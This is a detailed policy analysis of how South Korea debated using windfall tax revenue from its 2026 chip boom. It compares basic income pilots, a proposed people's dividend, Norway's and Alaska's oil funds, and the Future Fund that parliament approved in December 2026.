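On 10 June Lee shared an article about Okcheon and wrote that if a two-year pilot had such results, a permanent scheme would have a far greater effect. He may be right about individual families, who are more likely to move for a lasting income than a temporary one. The Korea Rural Economic Institute estimated that a nationwide rural scheme would cost about 5 trillion won a year. At 1.8 million won per person, that would cover about 2.8 million people, so "nationwide" must mean the shrinking counties, not everyone in the countryside.

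### The Economist interview

On the day Lee shared that article, The Economist published an interview in which he connected basic income with AI profits. Yoon and Jeon report that he said industries with enormous excess profits might require the country to re-examine its tax and distribution systems, and that using part of those profits for a basic income to support consumer spending could be a very useful option. Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* quotes him as saying that "new mechanisms such as a basic income grant" are needed.

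According to an old argument about spending, if machines replace workers, companies save on wages but lose customers, so supporting people's incomes may be in the companies' own interest. This argument applies better to the world economy than to South Korea's chip makers. SK hynix sells its memory mostly to foreign technology companies, so a basic income in South Korea would hardly increase its sales.

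Two days earlier Lee had sounded much more cautious. He said at his anniversary press conference that if South Korea acted alone on excess profits, "companies could all flee". He said that making companies return part of their earnings was in some ways like raising corporate tax, and that a mistake could mean "stomping on seedlings". According to Herald Business, he said workers, shareholders, the government and taxpayers all had some claim on the profits, but he had not reached a conclusion. Edaily reported that he wanted the excess tax revenue to go towards long-term investment in economic growth.

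The two statements are compatible if the first was about what South Korea should do now and the second was about what many countries may eventually have to do. The presidential office gave this explanation, saying that Lee had not meant any specific company and was describing a challenge that capitalism "may one day" face. Herald Business went further, interpreting the interview as a restatement of his view that the government should use surplus tax revenue well. That interpretation is less convincing, because a government does not need to re-examine its tax system to spend tax it has already collected.

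In May, Lee had denounced reports that Kim wanted to share company profits. He was correcting an account of what Kim had written, and did not say that sharing profits would be wrong. Any shareholder reassured by the May denial would have had good reason to be less reassured in June. On 24 June, Kim Min-seok, then prime minister, also said at a World Economic Forum meeting in China that he was considering how to link wealth from AI to basic income, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

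### Cost, targeting and votes

Critics of Lee's schemes usually begin with the cost. Paying the rural rate to all 51 million South Koreans would take about 92 trillion won a year, far more than the 63.2 trillion of excess tax revenue in 2026, itself an exceptional sum. Lee has responded by starting small, with one age group or a few counties. This keeps the cost down, but it also means that no scheme so far has tested his eventual goal of a universal payment large enough to partly live on.

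The second complaint is that equal payments waste money on the rich. A government with 50 trillion won can give everyone about 1 million won, or the poorest fifth about 5 million each. Defenders reply that universal payments need no income test, miss nobody and carry no stigma, and that taxes can recover the money from the rich, as the land tax would have done. Lee also argued in 2021 that basic income was "not cash welfare but economic policy", according to Park and Gu in *Yoon Seok-yeol, a Past-Oriented 'Knife-Wielding' Specialist*. That argument rather helps the critics, because poor households usually spend more of any extra money than rich ones, so a government that mainly wanted more spending would target them. The 2025 coupons moved towards such targeting.

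The local restriction has its own critics. In September 2020, researchers at the Korea Institute of Public Finance concluded that local currencies mostly shift sales from one area to another and cost money to print and manage. Lee, then governor, publicly attacked the state-run institute and called for an investigation of it. But the finding is close to common sense, because a villager who has to spend 150,000 won in Okcheon cannot spend it in Daejeon, the nearest large city. The objection is weaker against the rural pilot than against Gyeonggi's scheme, since one of the pilot's aims is to move trade from cities to dying villages.

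The People Power Party has long called these payments vote-buying. The timing gives this charge some support, because the rural payments began about three months before the local elections of June 2026. But the 2025 coupons went out after Lee had won, and recipients get the money however they vote. Demand for the payments also extends beyond Lee's party. Yeongyang, in conservative North Gyeongsang, joined the pilot and raises the payment to 200,000 won with local money. A sceptic could answer that this only shows that politicians of every party like handing out money before an election. The more serious danger is probably that a temporary pilot covering 36 counties becomes impossible to end, whatever the evaluation finds.

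### How far Kim's proposal continues this agenda

The one direct overlap between Kim's post and Lee's schemes is a basic income for farming and fishing communities, which was on Kim's list of uses. The chip boom was arguably already paying for it, because the supplementary budget of April 2026, which relied on a higher tax forecast, included 70.6 billion won to add counties to the pilot.

Kim was more cautious than Lee about where the money should come from. Lee's 2022 pledge required two new taxes, his idea about Nvidia required public ownership, and in the Economist interview he hinted at a different tax system. Kim asked only for a rule on spending tax that companies already owed. His reasoning was closer to Lee's remark about Nvidia than to the case for the rural pilot, which pays people to sustain a village. Kim thought citizens had helped to build an industry and deserved a return on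 it.

The form of payment differs too. Lee has mostly given people the same small sum in vouchers that soon expire, because he wanted them to spend it locally. Much of Kim's list would help people build something up over time, such as a business, a skill or a pension, and they could not use it for everyday local purchases.

The basic income pilot and Kim's proposed dividend differ most in regularity. Residents of pilot counties receive 150,000 won every month until the end of 2027, regardless of memory chip prices. Kim's dividend would be paid only in years when tax receipts exceeded the forecast, which did not happen from 2023 to 2025.

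## Norway's oil fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway and Alaska both save oil revenue in a fund so that the public can benefit after the oil is gone. Kim Yong-beom cited Norway as a model for the people's dividend. Norway has never paid its citizens a cash dividend, although AsiaNews described its fund as a way to "redistribute oil revenues to the population". Alaska has paid one every year since 1982, so it is closer to what most people thought Kim meant.

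### How oil money enters Norway's fund

The Norwegian state earns money from petroleum mainly by taxing oil and gas companies' profits at 78%, owning direct stakes in many fields, and collecting dividends from Equinor, the largest producer, of which it owns about two thirds. According to the Norwegian Government's *Background*, the law requires all of the state's net cash flow from petroleum to go into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. Each year the government withdraws money from the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue.

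Suppose the state collects 700 from oil and 1,500 from other taxes, and spends 2,000. All 700 goes into the fund, and the government takes out the 500 that other taxes don't cover. If oil revenue falls to 300 the next year, the government can still take out 500, so it need not cut spending on schools and hospitals.

The fund invests only abroad to avoid distorting the Norwegian economy, according to SDG16+'s *Sovereign Wealth Fund Norway*. If the government spent all its oil money at home, it would have to exchange large sums of foreign currency for kroner. The krone would rise, making Norwegian fish and machinery more expensive for foreign buyers. Wages would also rise as the government competed for workers. Economists call this "Dutch disease", after the trouble gas exports caused Dutch manufacturers. Investing abroad also spreads the risk across many countries and industries. Less than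 half of the fund's value now comes from oil and gas deposits, and the rest from investment earnings.

### The 3% rule

Since 2001, withdrawals have had to match, over time, the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. If a fund of 1,000 earns 5% while prices rise by 2%, the government can spend 30 and leave 1,020, which buys as much as 1,000 did a year earlier. The government may withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in a boom.

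In its draft budget for 2026, Norway's government planned to withdraw 579 billion kroner ($57.4 billion), or 2.8% of the fund, Energy Market Price (2025) reported. That is about $10,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, but they receive it as public services and lower taxes rather than as individual payments.

A weakness of the rule is that it lets the government spend more when share prices rise quickly, whether or not the country needs it. According to the IMF (2025), the fund grew from about 400% of mainland GDP (which excludes oil, gas and international shipping) in 2023 to about 490% in 2024. At 3%, the amount the government could withdraw rose from 12% of mainland GDP to 14.7%. The IMF criticised Norway's spending as rising and procyclical, which means that it grows in good times, when the economy needs it least. It thought that changing the 3% figure would solve only part of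 the problem. NBIM, the branch of the central bank that manages the fund, similarly notes in *Withdrawals from the GPFG and potential trade offs* that withdrawals have paid for growing deficits in recent years.

### Alaska's constitutional deposit and dividend formula

Alaskan voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties (payments it receives as owner of the minerals) and similar income must go into the fund, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* describes the programme as "funded by taxes on oil wealth", but the required deposit does not include oil taxes. On a typical lease, the royalty is an eighth of the oil's value, so the state receives $12.50 when a company sells $100 of oil, and at least $3.13 of that must go into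 the fund. Alaska spends most of the rest, whereas Norway puts all its oil income into its fund before spending any of it.

Alaska's first dividend plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The state defended this partly as a reward for past contributions, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it treated newcomers unequally. Alaska then paid everyone the same. A people's dividend justified by past contributions, as Kim's was, would raise the same question about newcomers.

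Today, residents who have lived in Alaska for at least 12 months can receive the dividend, and children qualify too. The formula that the state used until 2016 adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21% of the total and gives half of that to residents. With income of $2 billion a year, the five-year total is $10 billion, and residents share $1.05 billion. That is $1,750 each for 600,000 people. If the fund then earns nothing for a year, the dividend falls by a fifth, to $1,400. Using five years of income softens the effect of a single bad year on the stock market, and the current year's oil price hardly affects the payment.

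### How politicians overrode the formula

Alaska followed the formula until it needed the money for other spending. Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and the state had no income tax or general sales tax to make up the lost revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year like any other spending, whatever the formula yields. Since 2018 a separate law has limited total withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, but it does not set how the money is divided between residents and the state budget.

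| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The payments for 2022 and 2024 include extra money for energy costs. In the 2025 budget dispute, the governor asked for a payment of almost $4,000 under the old formula. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) gives a typical dividend of around $2,000, which is more than the actual payment in most years since 2016.

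Some South Korean supporters of a fund see these annual decisions as a strength. Kang Nam-hoon, a professor at Hanshin University, praised Alaska for letting the people's representatives choose each year between dividends, services and reinvestment, according to Pressian's *반도체 호황에 커져가는 양극화 우려* (2026). This is democratic, but Alaskan families cannot count on next year's payment. Although Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for fifty years, an ordinary law failed to protect the dividend. A South Korean dividend that depended on an ordinary law would be just as vulnerable in a chip slump.

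### Employment and poverty in Alaska

A common objection to paying everyone is that some people will stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this with a method called synthetic control. Every Alaskan became eligible at once, so they could not compare recipients with other Alaskans. Instead, they combined other US states into an artificial Alaska that closely matched the real one before the dividend began in 1982, then checked whether the two diverged afterward.

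For example, suppose 64% of Alaskans had jobs before the dividend, compared with 60% of people in state A and 70% in state B. A mixture of 60% state A and 40% state B also gives 64%. If employment later rises to 61% in A and 71% in B, the mixture reaches 65%. If Alaska's employment is also 65%, the dividend's estimated effect is zero. The real calculation uses more states and several years of data.

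Jones and Marinescu found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They argue that some people may have worked less, but that Alaskans created jobs by spending the dividend locally. As evidence, they found that employment did better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

This is good evidence that a dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year does not lead large numbers of people to stop working. It is much weaker evidence about an income that people could live on. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, just before the first dividend, which may have encouraged people to work and hidden a small negative effect. Oil and foreign investments funded the local spending. A South Korean dividend would add less to total spending if the government cut other programmes to pay for it.

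The dividend appears to reduce poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2% to 3% of the population. Such estimates assume that people would earn the same without the dividend, which Jones and Marinescu's result makes plausible, and that the state would not otherwise have spent the money on the poor. Four dividends came to about $13,000 in 2022 but only $4,000 in 2025, an eighth of the US poverty line of around $32,000 for a family of four. Cutting the dividend is a harsh way to balance a budget, because a $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

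### State-owned oil and privately owned chips

| | Norway | Alaska | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the source of the money | The state | Mostly the state | Samsung's and SK hynix's shareholders |
| The state's claim | 78% tax on profit, plus its own stakes | Royalties and taxes | Corporate tax of up to 25% of profit |
| What happens to the source | It runs out | It runs out | It rises and falls with the memory cycle |
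| Form of the benefit | Public services | Cash and public services | Not settled in Kim's post |

Norway and Alaska have a stronger claim to oil money than South Korea has to chip profits, because the oil belongs to the public, which can charge companies for extracting it as any owner would. Samsung's shareholders own its factories and paid for them. The public can tax their profits, but it needs a different argument to claim a share as an owner. Oil fields also can't be moved, so Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and still find companies willing to drill. A memory company facing such a rate could build its next factory in Japan or the United States.

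Norway and Alaska also save because every barrel they sell leaves one fewer in the ground. Selling memory chips does not use up South Korea's ability to make them, and its skills may even improve. Its reason for saving is the risk of a slump. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, and the company paid no corporate tax for the first time in 52 years, the lawmaker Kim Jong-min wrote in NewsTomato.

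Saving for slumps requires a different kind of fund from Norway's. If South Korea had saved all 113.9 trillion won of its excess tax revenue from 2021 and 2022, Norway's rule would have let it spend about 3.4 trillion a year, but the shortfall in 2023 alone was 56.4 trillion. A reserve for slumps has to pay out most of its money when a slump comes, so it cannot also finance a permanent dividend. A government that wanted both would have to split the money between two funds.

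The size of the fund is an even greater obstacle. Norway's fund holds more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Even if South Korea could put all of Samsung's and SK hynix's forecast 2026 operating profit, 651 trillion won, into a fund, paying out 3% a year would give each person about 383,000 won annually, or less than $300. Norway built its fund through decades of deposits, drawn from a much larger share of the income from each barrel, and has far fewer people to divide it among.

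South Korea would also be saving while in debt. *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* (여, 2026) reports that economists have criticised the Future Fund as a reservoir built with borrowed money. Suppose the government puts 100 trillion won into a fund that earns 5% when it could have repaid debt that costs 3%. The fund earns 5 trillion won a year, but the net gain is only 2 trillion, or about 39,000 won a person. The fund might also lose a third of its value in a bad year, while the debt stays the same.

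The lesson from Norway and Alaska that best applies to South Korea is to spend a fund's returns rather than the money deposited in it. Kim's dividend would stop when memory-chip prices fall, but a payment based on a fund's average value over several years would not.

### The case for investing abroad

South Korea has a strong reason to follow Norway in investing abroad. If its fund owned shares in Samsung and SK hynix, a memory-chip slump would reduce both tax receipts and the value of the fund just when the government needed the money. The Kospi fell by half between June and November 2026, which gives an idea of how quickly that could happen.

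Exporters outside the chip industry also have a reason to want a fund that invests abroad. A company that sold a product for $100 earned about 149,000 won on 12 May but only about 133,500 at early December exchange rates, 10% less. When a fund exchanges won for dollars to invest abroad, it weakens the won a little, which helps these exporters. Kim Yong-beom suggested something similar on 28 June, writing that excess liquidity should go into overseas investments and a "future response fund", Nam reported.

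A fund that copied Norway's by buying a broad range of foreign shares would still lose money in an AI slump, though less than one full of South Korean chip shares. American technology companies make up a large part of the world's stock markets, and several of them are major customers for South Korean memory chips. The sell-off in AI shares in November was worldwide. For better protection, South Korea would need to hold fewer technology shares and more bonds than Norway does.

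The government has mostly chosen to invest at home. The Future Fund will finance programmes for young people, the regions, education and AI projects, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). A separate strategic fund, due to start in 2027 with at least 20 trillion won, will buy long-term stakes in AI, chip and data-centre companies, according to 서울신문's *한국판 전략형 국부펀드 내년 가동… 초기 자본금 20조원+α* (2026). The strategic fund might help the country develop new industries, but it is a poor way to save for a chip slump because it puts more public money into the industry on which tax revenue already depends. Money Today's *초과세수로 노르웨이 같은 국부펀드를* (2026), an editorial published during the parliamentary debate, called for a fund like Norway's instead.

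### Oh Jun-ho's fund

At a forum on 25 June, Oh Jun-ho, a former chairman of the small Basic Income Party, proposed a fund that would receive 100 trillion won a year from additional tax revenue and other excess gains of the chip industry. The fund would reinvest its returns for the first ten years, and after 30 years it could pay every citizen a dividend of more than 600,000 won. Nam does not specify whether the dividend would be monthly or yearly, or how many years the deposits would continue.

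Arithmetic can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose the fund receives 100 trillion won at the end of each year for n years, reinvests everything and then pays out its real return, r, to 51 million people. Each person gets:

yearly payment = 100 trillion won × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ 51 million

With ten deposits and a return of 3%, that is about 674,000 won a year. The next table also covers longer and shorter deposit periods. All sums are in today's money and assume a constant population.

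| Years of deposits | Payments start after | Real return 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 10 | 0.67 million won a year | 0.94 million | 1.23 million |
| 30 | Year 10 (amount after year 30) | 1.85 million | 2.51 million | 3.19 million |
| 30 | Year 30 | 2.80 million | 4.40 million | 6.51 million |
| 3 | Year 10 | 0.22 million | 0.32 million | 0.43 million |
| 3 | Year 30 | 0.40 million | 0.71 million | 1.15 million |

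Oh probably meant 600,000 won a month. Even at a 3% return, a fund that received ten deposits could pay 600,000 won a year as soon as the reinvestment period ended, so there would be little reason to mention 30 years. Paying 600,000 won a month, or 7.2 million a year, does require about 30 years of deposits. It also requires a real return of about 5.3% a year if the fund pays nothing before year 30, or about 10% if it starts paying out all its returns after year 10. Norway's fund has earned a little over 4% a year after inflation since 1998. At 4%, and with no payments for 30 years, Oh's fund could pay about 367,000 won a month. If Oh was counting in future won, the target would be easier to meet, but after 30 years of 2% inflation 600,000 won would buy what about 331,000 buys now.

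The deposits are harder to believe than the returns. In June the government expected Samsung and SK hynix to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026). Oh's fund would need almost all of that increase every year for decades. Under the 2026 rules on grants to local governments and schools, depositing 100 trillion won would also have required about 167 trillion in extra tax. Oh seems to have seen the difficulty, as he later wrote on Facebook that the discussion should cover all of the industry's profits, not only additional tax revenue. He said other speakers had suggested public stakes in companies or higher corporate taxes on the largest ones. Those ideas could raise more money, but at shareholders' expense, which Kim had said his proposal would avoid.

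In a survey of 800 South Korean adults on 18 June for Pressian and a non-profit polling network, 66% supported creating a public fund from the chip industry's gains. This support does not show how long they would be willing to wait for a payment.

The wait matters most if the boom is short. After three deposits, and at a return of 3%, the fund would pay each person about 224,000 won a year from year 11, or less than 19,000 won a month. If the government handed out the same 300 trillion won directly, each person would receive about 5.9 million won. The fund would need 26 years of payments to match that sum, so someone who was 40 at the first deposit would be about 76 by then. The fund would still have its principal, however, and could keep paying that person's children.

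## The Future Fund approved in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly approved the Future Fund, which will receive tax revenue from the chip boom. The government will spend part of the money on projects each year and save the rest for years when revenue falls. Kim Yong-beom had asked in May for a standing rule on the boom's proceeds. The fund is the closest the government has come to such a rule, but it pays no dividend.

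### From Kim's post to the vote

In mid-June, officials expected at least 15 trillion won of excess tax revenue in 2026. They were considering an investment fund or a sovereign wealth fund instead of debt repayment or a supplementary budget, according to *Government weighs future investment fund, sovereign wealth fund for surplus tax revenue* (Kim Yong-hun, 2026). Kim Yong-beom wrote of a "future response fund" on 28 June. A week later, Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a fund with that name at a meeting with Democratic Party leaders, The Korea Times reported. Lee confirmed the plan on 13 July. English-language newspapers call it both the "Future Response Fund" and the "Future Fund". Because the announcement came so soon after his post, Kim Yong-beom was probably previewing a decision that the government had nearly made, whatever the status of the May post.

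In July, officials also began saying "additional" rather than "excess" tax revenue. The budget ministry translates the new term as "windfall revenue." Segye Ilbo's *‘초과→추가세수’ 용어 변경 왜* (2026) attributes the change to budget rules. Parliament can assign windfall revenue to a fund in the ordinary budget, whereas spending excess tax revenue during the year requires a supplementary budget.

The budget ministry published its plan on 21 August, and the Cabinet approved a fund of 162.3 trillion won on 1 September. The People Power Party opposed it until the last day. On 2 December the two parties' floor leaders agreed to create the fund, tighten parliament's control over it and allow the government to redeem bonds with its reserves, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). They also added 4.1 trillion won to the government's spending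 plan.

### How money enters and leaves the fund

Jun's *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026) and Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026) describe how the August plan works.

1. The budget ministry calculates the average annual growth of domestic tax revenue over the past ten years. Domestic taxes exclude customs duties and several earmarked taxes.
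2. It uses that growth rate to set a benchmark for the coming year.
3. It subtracts the benchmark from the receipts forecast in the budget. The difference is windfall revenue and goes into the fund.
4. If receipts later fall below the benchmark, the government can move money from the fund back to the general budget.
5. The government can add part of any excess tax revenue, money left from past budget surpluses and the fund's own investment returns.

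Total national tax revenue is slightly broader than the measure in the plan, but it shows how the formula behaves. It rose from 217.9 trillion won in 2015 to 373.9 trillion in 2025, an average of 5.55% a year. Two more years of growth at that rate give a benchmark of about 416.5 trillion for 2027. The government forecasts 584.4 trillion, so 167.9 trillion counts as windfall revenue. The next table shows the results with a different decade and starting level.

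| Starting level (trillion won) | Decade used for growth | Growth per year | Benchmark for 2027 | Windfall revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 373.9 (2025 receipts) | 2015–2025 | 5.55% | 416.5 | 167.9 |
| 373.9 (2025 receipts) | 2014–2024 | 5.06% | 412.7 | 171.7 |
| 373.9 (2025 receipts) | 2012–2022 | 6.91% | 427.3 | 157.1 |
| 415.4 (2026 supplementary budget) | 2015–2025 | 5.55% | 438.4 | 146.0 |
| 478.6 (2026 estimate of September) | 2015–2025 | 5.55% | 505.2 | 79.2 |

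Changing the starting level affects the result far more than changing the decade (almost 90 trillion won versus about 15 trillion), because starting in 2026 means counting much of the boom as normal. The official figure of 158.5 trillion won covers only domestic taxes, so it should not match any row exactly.

The starting level will matter more once the record includes the boom years. Suppose receipts fall to 500 trillion won in 2029. If the ministry keeps extending the 416.5 trillion benchmark at 5.55% a year, it reaches 464 trillion, and the government has to save 36 trillion. If the ministry instead starts again from the 2027 forecast of 584.4 trillion and uses the 8.2% annual growth since 2017, the benchmark is 684 trillion. The government could then withdraw 184 trillion even though it collected far more than in 2025.

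The National Assembly Budget Office, parliament's forecaster, expects 167.8 trillion won of windfall revenue in 2027, some in 2028 and none in 2029 or 2030, according to *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026). The windfall could disappear even if chip profits stayed high, because the benchmark used to measure it could rise to match the higher revenue, though the office may simply expect profits to fall.

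### What the 201.5 trillion won consists of

Of the 162.3 trillion won in the September proposal, 158.5 trillion is windfall revenue and 3.8 trillion comes from other sources, such as deposits from the government's special accounts, though some newspapers described the whole amount as windfall revenue. The fund grew after the September forecast added 56.2 trillion won of excess domestic tax revenue for 2026. Of that, 5 trillion goes towards issuing fewer bonds and 10.8 trillion to local governments, which leaves at most 40.4 trillion. The government still has to cover gaps in other accounts and funds, and a budget ministry official put the final transfer at 39.2 trillion, The Korea Herald reported. Adding this to the 162.3 trillion gives the expected total of 201.5 trillion.

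Newspapers also published different figures for how the government would use the original 162.3 trillion. They agree once the reserves are in two parts.

| Use in the September proposal | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Projects in 2027 | 45.4 |
| Reserves inside the four project accounts | 7.5 |
| Issuing fewer government bonds | 12.5 |
| Central reserve | 96.9 |
| Total | 162.3 |

*53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (Financial News, 2026) counts the 7.5 trillion won with the projects, giving 52.9 trillion for the four accounts and 109.4 trillion for everything else. *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은* (김, 2026) counts it with the central reserve, giving idle reserves of 104.4 trillion.

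In December parliament cut project spending to 39.0 trillion won, and the planned reserve rose to 129.2 trillion. Together these make 168.2 trillion, which leaves 33.3 trillion of the new total for other uses. That probably includes 12.5 trillion for issuing fewer bonds, 6.9 trillion for projects that parliament moved to other budgets, 5 trillion for the state housing fund and the 4.1 trillion that parliament added to the budget. These items come to 28.5 trillion, so almost 5 trillion is unexplained.

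All of these sums, including the fund's 201.5 trillion won, are still only planned. Most of the money depends on tax that companies and workers will pay during 2027. If the forecast is too high, the reserve will be smaller than planned.

### What the fund pays for

| Account | September proposal, with reserves (trillion won) | Approved projects (trillion won) | Examples from the September proposal |
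|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 | 6.4 | First-job support, youth opportunity funds |
| Growth | 14.2 | 13.7 | AI development, a stake in the power company KEPCO |
| Regions | 15.3 | 9.8 | Grants for regional growth, local service centres |
| Education and talent | 10.1 | 9.0 | Scholarships at regional national universities, internships |

The largest project on the September list was the development of advanced AI models, at 4.7 trillion won. The growth account also supports seven other fields, including small nuclear reactors, fusion, quantum technology and aerospace. The regions account was to expand the rural basic income, the only payment on Kim's May list that goes to everyone in a given place.

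None of the four accounts contains a cash dividend for all citizens. Financial News (2026) reported that the September proposal did include some cash for particular groups, which a People Power Party lawmaker criticised as out of place in a fund for the future. Parliament then moved 11 projects to the general budget and other funds, including a child allowance and grants for marriages and births. People will still get these payments, so the cut from 45.4 to 39.0 trillion won mostly moves spending to other accounts and saves the government little.

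Some projects had a weak connection to growth. According to 김, the proposal included 5.67 billion won for official residences for ministers and vice ministers and 100 billion won for allowances and incentives for staff of public institutions. 이 (2026) found in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* that 125 of the 131 spending projects were included at the amount ministries had requested, or as additions or increases. Ministries normally expect the budget office to cut their requests, so a 95% acceptance rate suggests that officials had more money than they had well-examined projects to spend it on.

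The parties used the fund for everyday spending on the day they created it. The 4.1 trillion won they added to the budget comes from the fund's reserves, and the increases they agreed include childcare fees for children under three, nursery meals and allowances for veterans. These may be good uses of public money, but they recur every year, and the reserves were meant for a slump.

### Whether to repay debt first

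The People Power Party wanted to use the money to pay down the national debt, which is likely to approach 1,700 trillion won by 2030. Others had made the same argument before the fund existed. On 6 May, the Asia Business Daily column *Will All Excess Tax Revenue Be Spent Through the Supplementary Budget?* urged the government to repay bonds first and prepare for a recession in 2028.

The presidential office conceded that this was "not entirely wrong". But according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026), an official asked, "if we do that next year, what should we do the year after?" The official argued that the revenue might not come again, so a large repayment in one year would not be stable debt management. This is a poor reason to avoid repayment, because even a single repayment lowers interest costs permanently.

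The official also cited Lee's argument that spending 100,000 won today is right if it creates 1 million won tomorrow. That return would justify borrowing, let alone using spare tax revenue, but few public projects return ten times their cost. The proposal also included a 15 billion won subsidy for building hotels outside Seoul, which seems unlikely to return that much. Lee's argument also applies only to the 39 trillion won for projects, while most of the fund will stay in reserve.

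Saving the reserve would have about the same financial benefit as using it to repay debt. At an interest rate of 3%, redeeming bonds with the whole 129.2 trillion won would save about 3.9 trillion won a year, and safe investments would earn a similar amount. The difference would be larger in a slump, because a government that had repaid its debt would have to issue new bonds and might need a supplementary budget to spend the proceeds. A government with a fund can use money it already has, which is useful when parliament is slow but is also what the opposition disliked about the fund.

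The final deal allows the government to redeem bonds from the reserve but does not appear to require it. Either way, the debt will fall from 51.6% of GDP to 48.3% in 2027, according to the September budget, because GDP is growing faster than the debt (赵, in *借半导体红利重注AI！韩国820万亿预算落地*).

### How much parliament controls

The government must submit the fund's spending plan to parliament every year, as it does for any other fund. The dispute was over changes to the plan after parliament had voted on it. South Korean law lets the government change the main spending items of financial funds by up to 30% without returning to parliament, and those of project funds by up to 20%. The bill gave the Future Fund the 30% limit, although the fund would pay for many projects.

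A Democratic Party official defended this as consistent with existing funds, according to Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026). A People Power Party official called the fund a second set of accounts with an unclear purpose and pointed out that even a supplementary budget of 1 trillion won has to pass two committees and a full vote. The government's side replied that every fund goes through the National Assembly's budget review. The two sides are describing different stages, since parliament approves the original plan but not later changes to it.

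The agreement of 2 December lowered the limit to 20%. By changing every item by the maximum, the government could move 7.8 trillion of the 39.0 trillion won, down from 13.6 trillion under the original proposal. As 임 notes, the items are so large that critics still call the fund the government's pocket money. Changing every item by the full 20% would be unusual, but the government could shift several trillion won without a vote.

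Like the opposition, the finance committee had concerns about the fund. Its review report on the bill warned that the fund had an unstable source of revenue, wide government discretion and weak parliamentary control, Segye Ilbo reported in October. A lower limit partly addresses the complaint about discretion, but it does not restrict the reserve, which the government said in September it could use without a supplementary budget "when policy needs arise". Almost any spending could meet that description. A list of conditions for using the reserve, such as a specified fall in tax receipts, would have limited the government's discretion and given parliament more control.

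### Schools and local governments

The fund could be so large partly because the government changed how it shares revenue with education offices and local governments. Under the old fixed percentages, they would have received about 63 trillion of the 158.5 trillion won in windfall revenue.

For schools, the plan ended a link to tax revenue that had existed since 1972. The new grant depends on the previous year's grant, the average growth of nominal GDP over three years (g) and the average change in the school-age population over three years (p):

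new grant = previous grant × (1 + g) × (1 + 0.35 × p)

If nominal GDP grows by 6% a year and the school-age population falls by 2.5%, the grant rises by 5.1%. Without the factor of 0.35, which softens the effect of falling pupil numbers, it would rise by 3.4%. If the formula produces a cut, the government makes up the difference.

Before the announcement, Asia Business Daily's *Will the Future Response Fund Exceed 100 Trillion Won* estimated the 2027 grant at about 80.3 trillion won under this kind of formula, compared with 76.4 trillion in 2026 and roughly 100 trillion under the old system. Regional education superintendents demanded that the government keep the fixed share. Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, promised "absolutely no reduction in the education budget". The estimate is consistent with Park's promise, since schools would get more than in 2026, but they would get about 20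 trillion won less than under the fixed share the superintendents wanted to keep.

The government has the better case on the formula. In 2025 South Korea had 5.91 million people aged 3 to 17, down from 8.8 million fifteen years earlier, and it is hard to see why a chip boom should raise school budgets by almost a third in one year. The old link also cut school funding when chip profits collapsed, which the new guarantee prevents. But the superintendents have some reason to worry about where the savings go. Only the savings from tax revenue below the ten-year trend are reserved for the education and talent account, which also has to support universities, nurseries and adult learning.

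Local governments keep their percentage of domestic taxes, but it is now calculated after money goes into the fund. In an example from 김, a local share of 19.24% yields 19.24 won on tax revenue of 100 won, but only 13.47 won if 30 won goes into the fund first. On windfall revenue of 158.5 trillion won, local governments lose about 30.5 trillion won, while the fund's regions account will spend 9.8 trillion won on projects. Local councils could have spent the lost money as they liked, but ministries choose or approve the fund's projects. The councils still get their full share of the excess tax revenue for 2026, and the government may give them extra help in a slump.

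### Spending in a boom

By September there was broad agreement that a sudden rise in revenue should go into some kind of reserve, according to Segye Ilbo, although the People Power Party still opposed the fund itself. Such a reserve steadies spending only if the government limits its spending in good years.

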